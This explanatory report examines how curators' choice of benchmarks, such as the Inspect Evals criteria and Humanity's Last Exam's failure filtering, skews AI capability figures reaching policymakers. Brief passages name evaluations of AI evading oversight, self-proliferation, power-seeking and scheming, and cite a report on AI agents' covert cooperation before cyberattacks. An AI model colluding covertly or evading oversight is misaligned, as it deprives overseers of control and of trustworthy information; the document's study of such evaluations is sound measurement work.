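# How benchmark selection criteria distort the picture of AI capability given to policymakers

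## How benchmarks are chosen and how their scores reach policymakers

An AI benchmark is a standardised test made up of a fixed collection of tasks and a rule for scoring the results. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare AI models with each other, with earlier models and sometimes with people. Far more benchmarks exist than any one organisation can run, so anyone who wants to describe what AI can do has to choose some of them. The chosen group is a benchmark set, and whoever chooses it is its curator.

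Policymakers mostly encounter benchmarks as a percentage in a briefing or a sentence about how fast capabilities are growing. They don't see how the benchmarks were chosen, though the choice can change the score substantially. Suppose ten benchmarks cover a field, and a model scores 95% on six of them and 40% on the other four, for an average of 73%. A curator who keeps only the four hard ones, perhaps for the sensible reason that the other six no longer distinguish between good models, will report 40%. Both averages are correct, and the 33-point gap between them is selection bias, the difference between the average score on the chosen benchmarks and the average over the whole range of tasks that readers will draw conclusions about.

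Curators tend to prefer benchmarks that frontier models (the most capable at a given time) still fail, benchmarks that require a model to take actions rather than answer questions, and benchmarks from well-known laboratories. The maintainers of one public collection, Inspect Evals, have written down preferences of this kind, so the collection is a good place to study them.

### From a task to a score

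Inspect, free software for running evaluations, illustrates how a benchmark score is produced. It comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested frontier models since November 2023. UK AISI's *Components* page lists the building blocks: tasks, solvers, scorers and tools. A task holds the questions. A solver is the procedure for putting each question to the model, such as a single prompt or a long loop of attempts. Tools are what the model may use to answer, such as a web browser or a command line, and a scorer marks the result. Changing any of the four can change the same model's score.

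The marked attempts are then averaged into a score. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, UK AISI normally gave each model ten attempts at every task. Three successes in ten attempts gave a success rate of 0.3 for that task, and the model's score was the mean across tasks. On a toy benchmark of four tasks, a model with success rates of 1.0, 0.8, 0.3 and 0 would score 52.5%. AISI also computes a standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the task success rates by the square root of the number of tasks. In the toy example, the standard error is about 23 percentage points, so the score is almost useless. With 100 tasks and the same spread, it would be under 5 points.

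A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. The usual example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, such as working out how many rolls a baker has left after filling seven trays with twelve rolls each and selling fifty. Frontier models get nearly all such questions right, and the remaining differences of a few points between their scores may come from luck or faulty questions.

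In an agentic benchmark, the model takes a series of actions in an environment instead of giving one answer. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, has 500 tasks from real problem reports in 12 popular Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of the problem. It has to find the relevant files and change them so that the code passes the tests.

The distinction between "generation" and "agent" benchmarks is less clear than the labels suggest. UK AISI's *Evals*, an index of available benchmarks, lists DS-1000 twice, once tagged "generation" and once tagged "agent". Both entries contain a thousand data-science programming problems, but they differ in the set-up around the model, which is also chosen by someone.

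### From benchmark authors to ministers

Selection begins when a benchmark's designers decide what to ask and how hard to make the questions. AISI wrote its own biology and chemistry questions, which were so difficult that human experts, most of them with PhDs, scored only 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. By 2025 the best models beat the biology experts by 60%. That margin is relative to the experts' score, so the models scored about 61%, not 98%. Had AISI written easier questions, on which experts scored 80%, no model could have beaten them by more than 25%, because the maximum score is 100%.

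Companies then choose which results to include when they announce a new model, and their choices influence which benchmarks others use. When AISI introduced Inspect Evals to the public in November 2024, Allaire noted in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that the collection included most of the benchmarks that frontier developers commonly report. An analyst who picks benchmarks from this collection is therefore choosing partly from those that companies found worth reporting.

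Government institutes then choose among benchmarks again, as do the compilers of annual reports such as the Stanford AI Index. The International AI Safety Report, another annual report, is mainly about safety, but the *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) notes that its February 2026 edition also covers capability evaluations. AISI's remit is security, and its trends report covers cyber capabilities, chemistry and biology, autonomy, loss of control, safeguards and effects on society. The results come mostly from the institute's own internal tests. This selection suits a minister worried about misuse, but it is mostly irrelevant to one who wants to know whether AI could process benefit claims. AISI also warns that performance in controlled tests may not carry over to real use.

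The list of models also reflects choices, not all of them made by the institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on goodwill.

In UK AISI's trends report, the estimated lag of open-source models behind closed ones depends heavily on the benchmarks used. The lag was four months on the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which covers maths, coding, reasoning and multilingual ability. It was eight months on tasks from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a piece of work AI can complete, though AISI treats that figure as an upper bound. To explain the difference, AISI suggests that developers behind the leaders may tune their models harder for mainstream benchmarks, or that open models may cope worse with long agentic tasks.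 The report gives both figures, but a policymaker whose briefing included only the METR figure would think the lead was twice as long as one who saw only the Intelligence Index figure.

Someone then has to put the results into words. AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months. The UK government's press release for the trends report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, kept most of that detail, describing a doubling in "the duration of some cyber tasks" that AI can complete without human direction. In April 2026, after AISI had tested Anthropic's new model Mythos, ministers wrote an open letter to business leaders that gave AISI's assessment as "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months", compared with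 every eight months previously.

A careful reader of the letter can restore the missing words, because the letter is about cyber threats and the sentence just before concerns cyber capabilities, but someone who reads the sentence alone in a later briefing can't. Task length can be measured as doubling, but "capabilities" in general have no unit. The change of pace is also considerable, since doubling every four months means eightfold growth in a year, while doubling every eight months means a little under threefold.

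The ministers had described AISI's tests as finding Mythos "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than any model the institute had previously assessed. Ofcom, the communications regulator, then told operators of essential services in a letter that the model was "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities. According to The Record, a cyber security news site, AISI had also stressed significant limitations that complicate any comparison with real-world threats. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, published a policy brief in September 2025 with three questions that apply here: what exactly is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match?

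Benchmarks also have a role in EU law. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is classed as a model "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which are evaluated using tools that include "indicators and benchmarks". One study for the European Commission's research centre, in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes selecting a diverse set of existing benchmarks and reducing their scores to a simpler measure of capability. If regulators adopted this proposal, the choice of benchmarks would help decide which models face the stricter rules.

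*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) warns that a model could win approval on a saturated or strategically designed test yet have capabilities and risks quite different from those its score implies. *AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 review of the field's problems, concludes that benchmarking may be ill-suited to giving policymakers the assurances they require. In the United States, outsiders cannot examine how benchmarks are chosen. The White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier capabilities in August 2026 but is not releasing it publicly, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*.

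### The written criteria of Inspect Evals

Inspect Evals is an intermediate step on this path. AISI created it with Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. It began in May 2024 as a few worked examples for Inspect and included more than 120 benchmarks two years later.

In a 2025 funding proposal on Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, the maintainers listed AISI, METR, the research organisation RAND and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as users. An AISI staff member wrote there that CAISI, which evaluated the Chinese developer DeepSeek, had based its version of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, on the repository's public copy. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) names three audiences for the repository, including analysts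 who process performance data for decision-makers.

The repository matters mainly as a default place for busy analysts to find benchmarks that already work. That does not make it the source of any government's view. AISI's trends report rests mainly on internal tests, and many of the uses in the funding proposal are routine, such as checking that the equipment runs properly before a testing exercise or making sense of an odd result.

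The maintainers of Inspect Evals need a way to rank candidates because new benchmarks appear continuously, and judging the quality of each one takes time and often a subject expert. They are also understaffed. In 2025 they asked AISI to fund the equivalent of three full-time staff and got enough for 1.2. Their *Technical Contribution Guide* lists seven properties that earn a benchmark priority. The maintainers give reasons for fewer than half of these properties, and some of those reasons appear in the 2025 paper.

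| Property | What the maintainers look for | Reason they state |
|---|---|---|
| Established | Use or citations in published work | None |
| Challenging and unsaturated | Frontier models still struggle, or scores differ meaningfully between models | To tell models apart, by implication |
| Agentic | Tool use, planning or multi-step problem-solving, over simple questions and answers | None |
| Clearly scoped | A well-defined dataset, task structure and scoring method | None |
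| Verifiable | Others can replicate it, ideally from a reference implementation | Poor documentation makes results hard to reproduce |
| Comparable | Results already exist for at least one frontier model | To check that the new code gives similar scores |
| Credibly sourced | A major AI laboratory, credible academic group, well-known evaluation organisation or similar | None |

Comparability has the clearest rationale. Contributors run frontier models on part of a benchmark, and the maintainers expect results within 5% of the reference figures. Without those figures, the maintainers could hardly tell a weak model from a bug in the code. As a result, a benchmark nobody has yet run on a frontier model may not be accepted unless it meets what the maintainers call a "strong strategic need".

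The "or" in the wording on difficulty joins two different properties, whether frontier models struggle with a benchmark and whether it separates them. If every model scores 2%, frontier models are struggling, but the benchmark barely separates them. If three models score 70%, 80% and 90%, it separates them well, but the best model is not struggling much. A curator who wants to tell models apart should prefer the second benchmark. Abbas and colleagues combine the two properties, asking for benchmarks that are "challenging for frontier models with distinguishable performance".

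The maintainers give no reason for preferring agentic benchmarks, but it is probably that a shared collection saves the most labour on them. Allaire observed in 2024 that agent benchmarks had been slow and complicated to set up, and that with Inspect Evals a user could run them with a single command. This is a good engineering reason, but it doesn't show which kind of test is more informative for policymakers.

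The guide gives lower priority to benchmarks from less prominent sources. The maintainers generally turn away a benchmark that one person designed and nobody has published or adopted, unless there is strong evidence that it is credible and useful. Relying on reputation takes a team of 1.2 people less work than inspecting each benchmark, but it is not dependable. When the maintainers asked users for feedback in September 2025, detailed replies came from six people at AISI and two at CAISI. The complaints included crashes, badly configured tools and flaws in the underlying data. The maintainers' example of flawed data was SWE-bench, one of the most prominent benchmarks.

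Three of the seven properties also overlap, and in practice they come close to counting prominence three times. A benchmark from a major laboratory is likely to collect citations, and somebody is likely to have run it on a frontier model, so it meets the standards for "credibly sourced", "established" and "comparable". An equally careful test from a small university in Kampala might meet none of them.

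Abbas and colleagues write that filling gaps in the least-covered areas also influences their priorities as maintainers, and Inspect Evals' *Benchmark Implementation Methodology*, an earlier guide for contributors, includes it in the selection checklist. The repository's contents partly reflect this. Alongside the famous agent tests, Inspect Evals lists questions on 24 domains of Ugandan life and culture, Thailand's national school examination and a test of aviation regulations. It also includes many old and easy benchmarks, such as GSM8K. The seven properties are therefore preferences, which the maintainers have often set aside.

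Still, the aim of filling gaps conflicts with the other criteria on the list. An area is neglected partly because no major laboratory has published a widely cited benchmark for it. The maintainers also find their candidates in technical reports, an evaluation newsletter and community suggestions, which are unlikely to reveal what everyone has overlooked.

Abbas and colleagues themselves warn that central repositories could create "evaluation monocultures that miss important capability dimensions", and that an error in one shared implementation could spread to everyone who runs it. For an adviser, this means that four reports that agree about AI's abilities are weaker evidence than they seem if all four are based on the same benchmarks, run with the same code.

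### The register of May 2026

The maintainers of Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new benchmarks on 8 May 2026. *About the Register* explains that the single package had become too large to keep reliable, and that the thorough checks that protected users made contributing too hard. Contributors now keep each benchmark in their own public repository and submit a short file that points to it. The maintainers then list the benchmark in a register.

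The entry checks are light and almost entirely technical. According to the Inspect Evals user guide, software checks that the file is well formed, the repository is public, the entry points to one exact version and the name is not already taken. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, then reviews whether the code looks runnable, matches its description and is safe. Neither review covers whether the benchmark is saturated or agentic, or who made it. The maintainers still ask contributors to read their general guidelines, but these are "not mandatory for registry acceptance". They plan to show how far each entry meets their standards and let users decide how much that matters. They are also considering baseline standards for entry, so some of the earlier entry requirements may return.

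A benchmark by an unknown author, with no citations or frontier results, can now appear in the same documentation as one from a leading laboratory. Users may still not run it, because they have to fetch each registered benchmark from its own repository and set it up separately, while the older collection installs as one package. As of *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (Inspect Evals, 23 November 2026), the older collection's maintainers, a London nonprofit called Generality Labs, accept code changes only from contributors they have approved in advance and direct new benchmarks to the register. As models improve, more of the older collection's benchmarks will saturate, and the harder replacements will be outside it.

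Analysts who use the register therefore do much of the selecting themselves. If they search it for hard, agentic benchmarks from famous laboratories, they will end up with much the same set as before, and this time there may be no published criteria to explain why.

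## Deciding what the set should represent and checking its coverage

Before choosing benchmarks, an analyst has to decide what target domain they should represent, meaning the full range of tasks or abilities that readers will draw conclusions about. This domain depends on what the policymaker wants to know. If the analyst doesn't state it, readers will assume their own, probably a broad one such as "AI capability".

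### Three policy questions

A security minister mainly wants to know the most a model can do. If a model breaks into a company network in one attempt out of ten, an attacker can run it ten times, so the low success rate offers little protection. A labour ministry wants to know how well models do typical work. A benefits office that plans to let a model handle claims unsupervised wants to know what the model can reliably do.

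The same set of results can give three very different scores. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 30% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. Its average is 30%, but over ten attempts it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once and about a six in a million chance of succeeding every time. Even a model that succeeds 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of ten successes in a row.

The benchmarks should differ too. To find the most a model can do, an analyst needs hard tasks, good tools and repeated attempts. A hard agentic set suits this purpose because dangerous acts such as hacking take many steps, and easy questions would make the result less informative. Cybench and CVEBench, which asks agents to exploit 40 real vulnerabilities in web applications, are natural choices. A high score on them is stronger evidence than a low one, because better tools or more attempts might have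 turned a failure into a success.

A test set meant to represent typical work needs tasks in roughly the proportions in which people do them, including the dull and easy ones. GDPval, which has 220 tasks from 44 occupations, comes closer to this than any hacking test. A set meant to measure reliability needs tasks that the model nearly always gets right, repeated many times with small variations, because rare errors are the ones that matter to the benefits office.

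A hard agentic set misleads on both questions. It leaves out most of the easy tasks that fill a working day, so it understates how much of the work a model can do. A score of 40% on difficult hacking tasks is also almost no evidence of whether the model will copy an address correctly ten thousand times. An adviser could wrongly conclude that the model is too weak for office work, or that it must be able to fill in a form because it can hack a server.

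### How selection moves an average

A short formula gives the size of the distortion. Let *p* be the chance that a curator chooses a given benchmark and *s* the model's score on it, and let E stand for the average over the whole target domain. Benchmarks enter the set in proportion to *p*, so the average score of the chosen ones is E[*ps*] / E[*p*]. Subtracting the domain average, E[*s*], gives the selection bias:

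mean score of the chosen − mean score over the domain = Cov(*p*, *s*) / E[*p*]

The covariance, Cov(*p*, *s*), is E[*ps*] − E[*p*]E[*s*]. It is negative if the curator favours benchmarks with low scores, positive if the curator favours those with high scores, and zero if selection is unrelated to scores. When selection is partly random, the formula gives the expected bias for a large set, and the bias of any single set will be near that value.

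In an invented example, a model scores 90% on 60 of a field's 100 benchmarks and 40% on the other 40, for an average of 70%. A curator who prefers hard benchmarks selects 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones. The resulting set has 6 easy and 28 hard benchmarks, and the model averages 48.8% on it. In the formula, E[*p*] is 0.34 and the covariance is 16.6 − 23.8 = −7.2 points, so the bias is −7.2 / 0.34, or about −21 points.

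A bigger set doesn't help if the selection preference stays the same. A set of 3 easy and 14 hard benchmarks also averages 48.8%, so the 34-benchmark set looks more thorough but is no more accurate than one half its size.

Scores may also be too high if a curator picks benchmarks from company announcements, because companies have a reason to publish results on benchmarks where their models do well. If the curator also prefers hard benchmarks, the two errors may partly cancel, but nobody should rely on that.

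When *p* is zero for some kind of benchmark, the curator never picks it, and the set has no scores from which to estimate what is missing. The only way to notice the gap is to compare the set with a list of what it should contain.

### Three ways to list a target domain

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) separates criteria, which a test can measure directly, from constructs, which it cannot. Accuracy at arithmetic is a criterion and intelligence is a construct. A list of work tasks consists mostly of criteria, while a list of mental abilities consists of constructs and needs a theory to support it.

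#### Occupations and work activities

Governments already classify jobs and count the people in them, so an analyst can weight each kind of work by employment or wages. Researchers have mapped agent benchmarks to US occupations in this way. The OECD (2026) has compared its ratings of AI abilities with what occupations require. Office and administrative support jobs had the requirements closest to current AI abilities, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*.

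This list suits the question about typical work, but it leaves out activities outside paid work, such as a parent helping with homework or a terrorist looking for instructions for making a weapon. It also omits tasks that people do only because AI has made them practical. Even if AI's abilities match a job's requirements well, AI may not take over the job, because the OECD notes that the effects also depend on adoption, regulation and how firms organise work.

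#### Cognitive demands

A second kind of list breaks tasks down into the abilities they require. It is needed because a curator could report almost any level of "reasoning" by choosing among benchmarks that their creators present as tests of it. On four such benchmarks, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 59.1% on the science questions of GPQA, and 61.8% and 13.3% on the easy and hard halves of a maths olympiad benchmark.

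*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) explains such gaps with a test battery called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". The paper defines 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 and above, for demands such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and knowledge of the natural sciences. For example, in a classic puzzle about false beliefs, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

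The researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. Its agreement with a panel of five people averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. They then checked whether each benchmark measures what its designers claim. To pass, a benchmark's questions had to average at least level 2 on the claimed ability and vary enough in level to tell models apart. They also had to average below 2 on unrelated abilities.

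None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both counts. MedCalcBench, supposedly a test of medical calculation, depended mostly on finding the right details in the text. The researchers chose the thresholds themselves, and the rule on unrelated abilities is harsh, because a doctor doing such a calculation also has to find the details. Still, a benchmark's title is poor evidence of its construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure.

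ADeLe also rates models. For each scale, the researchers plot how a model's success rate falls as demand rises, and define its ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. In a preprint of the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) describe how this limits the effect of question selection. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B averaged 62% on the questions where knowledge of natural science was the main demand, and its ability was 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower the average to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3.

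That protects against a curator who prefers hard questions, as long as enough easier ones remain to fit the curve. The ratings also carry over to unfamiliar benchmarks, where a predictor trained on them ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 75% of the time, compared with 84% on familiar benchmarks and 50% for guessing.

But the benefits office can't answer its question with an ability score defined by 50% success. In a hypothetical case where a model's odds of success fall by a factor of 2.7 with each level of difficulty, a model with an ability of 4.3 would reach 95% success only on tasks at about level 1.4 or below.

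The scales cover only text, leaving out images and robots. They also leave out propensities (what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do), which *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) examines. The battery has few good questions at level 5 or above, although OpenAI's o1, the best model in the study, already answered 84% of the battery correctly and frontier models are now far stronger. ADeLe is itself a selection from popular benchmarks, most of which require no spatial reasoning or modelling of other minds. More than a third of its questions come from MMLU-Pro, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*.

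The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, released in trial form in June 2025, are coarser than ADeLe but cover a wider range of abilities. More than 50 experts helped to develop five-level scales for nine human abilities: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, physical manipulation, and robotic intelligence. Each level describes what AI can do "accurately and consistently", which is closer to the benefits office's question than ADeLe's 50% success threshold is.

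The experts placed AI between levels 2 and 3 across the scales. That rating is now well over a year old, and the field has changed greatly since. The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* makes updating the indicators a priority for 2026. Each scale ends at human equivalence, so it cannot measure abilities beyond the human range. The indicators also do not list dangerous uses. A draft indicator for consciousness appears only in the OECD's technical volume.

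#### Risks named in law

The third list comes from legislators. The Code of Practice for the EU AI Act's rules on the most powerful general-purpose models names four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It also lists capabilities and propensities that companies should consider when assessing those risks.

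A list like this suits a regulator, who needs some evidence on every named risk, however rare. It leaves out nearly everything useful a model does, and any harm the drafters did not foresee. It also names abilities without specifying tests for them, so someone has to decide which benchmark questions count as testing each ability.

### Bench-2-CoP: popular benchmarks against the EU's list

For *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) selected almost 195,000 benchmark questions. They found 23 commonly used benchmarks in the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and kept five that seemed relevant to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), BBQ (social bias), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning puzzles), CommonsenseQA and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). They added Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level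 academic questions, to see whether a newer benchmark would do better.

Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by marking which of 13 capabilities and 9 propensities each one tested. Three AI models labelled the same sample, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed best with the experts. Its agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect. Gemini then labelled the full collection.

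| What the question tests | Questions | Average share across the six benchmarks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 | 0.004% |
| Power-seeking | 15 | 0.10% |
| Self-reasoning | 11 | 0.23% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
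| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |
| Collusion or conflict with other AI systems | 0 | 0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one question can have several labels. Prandi and colleagues also grouped the labels under the Code's four risks, using their own judgement because the Code doesn't link the labels to the risks. Harmful manipulation had 88.2% coverage, CBRN risks 1.7%, cyber offence 0.8% and loss of control 0.4%.

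Even these small figures overstate the coverage. Of the 844 questions under loss of control, 813 are labelled "misalignment", and most of those are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories. Coverage of manipulation looks strong largely because any factual question counts as a test for hallucination, since a wrong answer is a false statement. Most of the 9,502 questions labelled as testing several media, such as images and sound, only describe a picture in words. The BBQ benchmark accounts for 96.4% of the coverage of bias.

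The large counts are less reliable than the zeros. MMLU contributes 115,700 questions, but Inspect Evals runs only 14,042. The difference matches the training and practice questions distributed with MMLU, which evaluators don't normally score. CommonsenseQA has the same problem, contributing 10,962 questions when Inspect Evals runs 1,221. If both were cut to their Inspect Evals sizes and the mix of labels stayed the same, hallucination would drop to about 21,000 questions and bias would become the most tested category by far, with about 54,000.

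Some of the labels look wrong as well. Gemini labelled 1,852 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a "tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways", and the same number as testing for hallucination. Prandi and colleagues take this as a sign that the exam addresses future risks. It seems more likely that Gemini gave the same set of labels to most hard academic questions. Those labels account for more than half of the study's coverage of CBRN risks.

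The check against experts was unlikely to catch errors in the rarest categories. If only 17 questions in the collection concern CBRN weapons, a sample of 597 had about a one-in-twenty chance of including even one of them.

The choice of benchmarks also made some gaps likely. The researchers left out coding benchmarks because they considered them less relevant to safety, although programming skill matters for cyberattacks and automated AI research. They also left out biosecurity tests from SecureBio that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported. They acknowledge that companies commission confidential tests from outside groups, but they aimed to examine the evidence that companies commonly disclose. The zeros are believable for that purpose. Six sets of written questions and answers were unlikely to test whether a model can copy itself to another computer.

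The gaps that Bench-2-CoP found are nearly the reverse of those that a preference for agentic benchmarks creates. Inspect Evals includes Google DeepMind's tests of self-proliferation and of getting around oversight, as well as PaperBench, in which agents replicate AI research papers. These agentic tests address three of the capabilities for which Prandi and colleagues found no coverage. But a curator who kept only the agentic benchmarks in Inspect Evals would lose BBQ, TruthfulQA and the other direct tests of bias and factual accuracy. A preference for agentic tests therefore fills gaps for a regulator worried about loss of control, but removes the evidence needed by one worried about discrimination in hiring.

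### A coverage audit, worked on the Inspect Evals catalogue

An analyst can check a set's coverage with a spreadsheet and a day or two of reading. The steps below use the Inspect Evals benchmarks in UK AISI's public index.

1. Write down the policy question and the categories of the target domain, with a weight for each, before looking at any benchmarks. Otherwise the categories tend to follow what is available. For typical work the weights could be shares of employment. For risks named in law, a minimum amount of evidence for each risk makes more sense.

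2. Decide what counts as one benchmark. The index has separate entries for the 2024, 2025 and 2026 papers of one American school mathematics competition, each with 30 problems. Counting questions instead of benchmarks would be worse, since WorldSense, a reasoning test built from synthetic descriptions, has 87,048 questions and Cybench has 39. The count here takes each entry as one benchmark.

3. Assign every benchmark to a category and count. Using the first category that the index gives for each entry, the result is as follows. The last column adds Inspect Harbor, a second collection in the same index, in which every entry has the tag "agent".

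| Category | Inspect Evals | Of these, tagged "agent" | With Inspect Harbor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reasoning | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Safeguards | 20 | 6 | 21 |
| Coding | 18 | 6 | 72 |
| Knowledge | 14 | 0 | 17 |
| Cybersecurity | 13 | 7 | 14 |
| Science | 11 | 2 | 20 |
| Assistants | 9 | 6 | 14 |
| Mathematics | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| Professional | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| Scheming | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Multimodal | 5 | 0 | 7 |
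| Law | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 129 | 31 | 222 |

4. Read some tasks from each benchmark and correct the labels, preferably with two people working separately. The index files BBQ under "Knowledge" and the questions on Ugandan culture under "Professional". The list on Inspect Evals' own home page has no "Professional" category at all, and places the same six benchmarks under other headings. An analyst could thus report six professional benchmarks or none without adding or removing a single test.

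5. Work out coverage, the share of categories that at least one task tests. On the index's own categories, Inspect Evals covers 11 out of 12. On the OECD's nine abilities it covers seven at most, because nothing in it has a model handle objects or control a robot. A covered category may still be thin. GDPval is the only entry that spans a wide range of occupations, and it has an average of five tasks for each.

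6. Apply the selection rule and count again. If the rule is to keep only agentic benchmarks, 31 remain and coverage falls from 11 categories to 7. Reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and multimodal tests disappear, while cybersecurity grows from 10% of the set to 23%. The shares kept are the *p* of the formula above: 54% for cybersecurity, 17% for professional tasks and zero for knowledge. Adding Inspect Harbor also changes the balance, raising the share of coding from 14% to 32%.

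7. Compare scores on the benchmarks kept with scores on a sample of those dropped, from published results or a few cheap runs. If they are similar, the rule has done little to the average, whatever it has done to coverage. If they differ, the formula gives the likely size of the bias.

8. Go back to the policy question. For the security minister, the cut to 31 benchmarks is mostly an improvement, because it keeps seven tests of hacking and three from the "Scheming" category. The benefits office would lose DocVQA, with its 5,349 questions about images of documents, which is the closest thing in the collection to reading a claim form.

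## Choosing benchmarks that current models fail

Researchers have a sound statistical reason to prefer hard benchmarks. Suppose two models have long-run accuracies of 98% and 99% on easy questions. On a 500-question test, the weaker model will tie or beat the stronger one about one time in eight. If the same models' accuracies on harder questions are 40% and 60%, this will almost never happen on a test of the same length. Easy tests also hide progress, because a model that scores 98% can gain only two more points, however much it improves. By early 2025, the leading models scored over 90% on MMLU, which had once been a difficult test.

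A curator can get hard questions by asking experts for problems that experts find hard, or by keeping the questions that certain models get wrong. The second method, filtering on failure, makes the test's difficulty depend on which models were used and when. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) used both methods.

### How HLE's organisers chose its questions

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, released HLE in January 2025. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), nearly 1,000 specialists wrote the questions, and the organisers offered them $500,000 in prizes and co-authorship of the paper. Each question needed one short answer that a grader could check, such as the number of paired tendons that a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. The organisers ruled out open-ended questions and anything related to weapons of mass destruction.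 The second exclusion is another reason to doubt the labels that credited HLE with covering CBRN risks.

Before a contributor could submit a question, software tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which were frontier models at the time. It also tested questions without images on o1-mini and o1-preview. A question that required an exact answer, such as a number, passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question, which had at least five options, could pass even if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

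Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored these questions and suggested revisions. In a second round, the organisers and the best reviewers chose which questions to include. The rubric gave low grades to easy questions that models happened to get wrong, to limit the number of trick questions in the exam. But reviewers did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

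This process produced 2,700 public questions and a private set. After the release, the organisers paid the public to report errors. They also looked for questions that a model could answer only with a search engine, and removed those that were easy to find online. They fixed the final number at 2,500 in April 2025.

### Scores since the launch

Scores have risen steeply. The table draws on Phan and colleagues' results, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025), the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page, and two snapshots of independent tests from Artificial Analysis, *Humanity's Last Exam* and *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*.

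| Date | Model | Score | Source |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Early 2025 | GPT-4o | 2.7% | Phan and colleagues |
| Early 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | Phan and colleagues |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini (text-only questions) | 13.4% | Phan and colleagues |
| April 2025 | Best model listed (text-only questions) | 18.6% | Scale AI |
| May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | Scale Labs |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 55.5% | Artificial Analysis |
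| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.4% | Artificial Analysis |

The testers use their own set-ups and may not cover the same models, so small differences between their scores mean little. Scale Labs' highest score in late November 2026 was 54.8%, below the figure Artificial Analysis had reported a month earlier.

HLE separates models better now than it did at first. In early 2025 most models scored below 10%. The leading models now have scores spread across the middle of the scale, where there is the most room for scores to differ in either direction.

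### Why a filtered score rises by itself

A model may get a question wrong on the first attempt and right on the second, so a curator who keeps questions that the model failed once will keep some that it usually gets right.

Suppose a curator tests a model on 300 questions, and the model has a 10% chance of solving each of the first hundred, a 50% chance on each of the second hundred and a 90% chance on each of the third, for an average of 50%. After one attempt at each question, the curator keeps only the ones the model failed, which will be about 90, 50 and 10 from the three groups, or 150 in all. The model's score on those 150 is zero because the curator chose them that way. If the same model tries them again, it will get about 9 + 25 + 9 = 43 right, or 29%, without having improved.

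In general, let *p* be the model's chance of solving a question. The question survives the filter with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected score on a retest is

E[*p*(1 − *p*)] / E[1 − *p*]

where E is the average over all the candidate questions. If *p* is spread evenly from 0 to 1, then E[*p*] is 1/2 and E[*p*²] is 1/3. The top of the fraction is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 and the bottom is 1/2, so the expected score is one third. A score of zero at selection rebounds to 33% with no progress.

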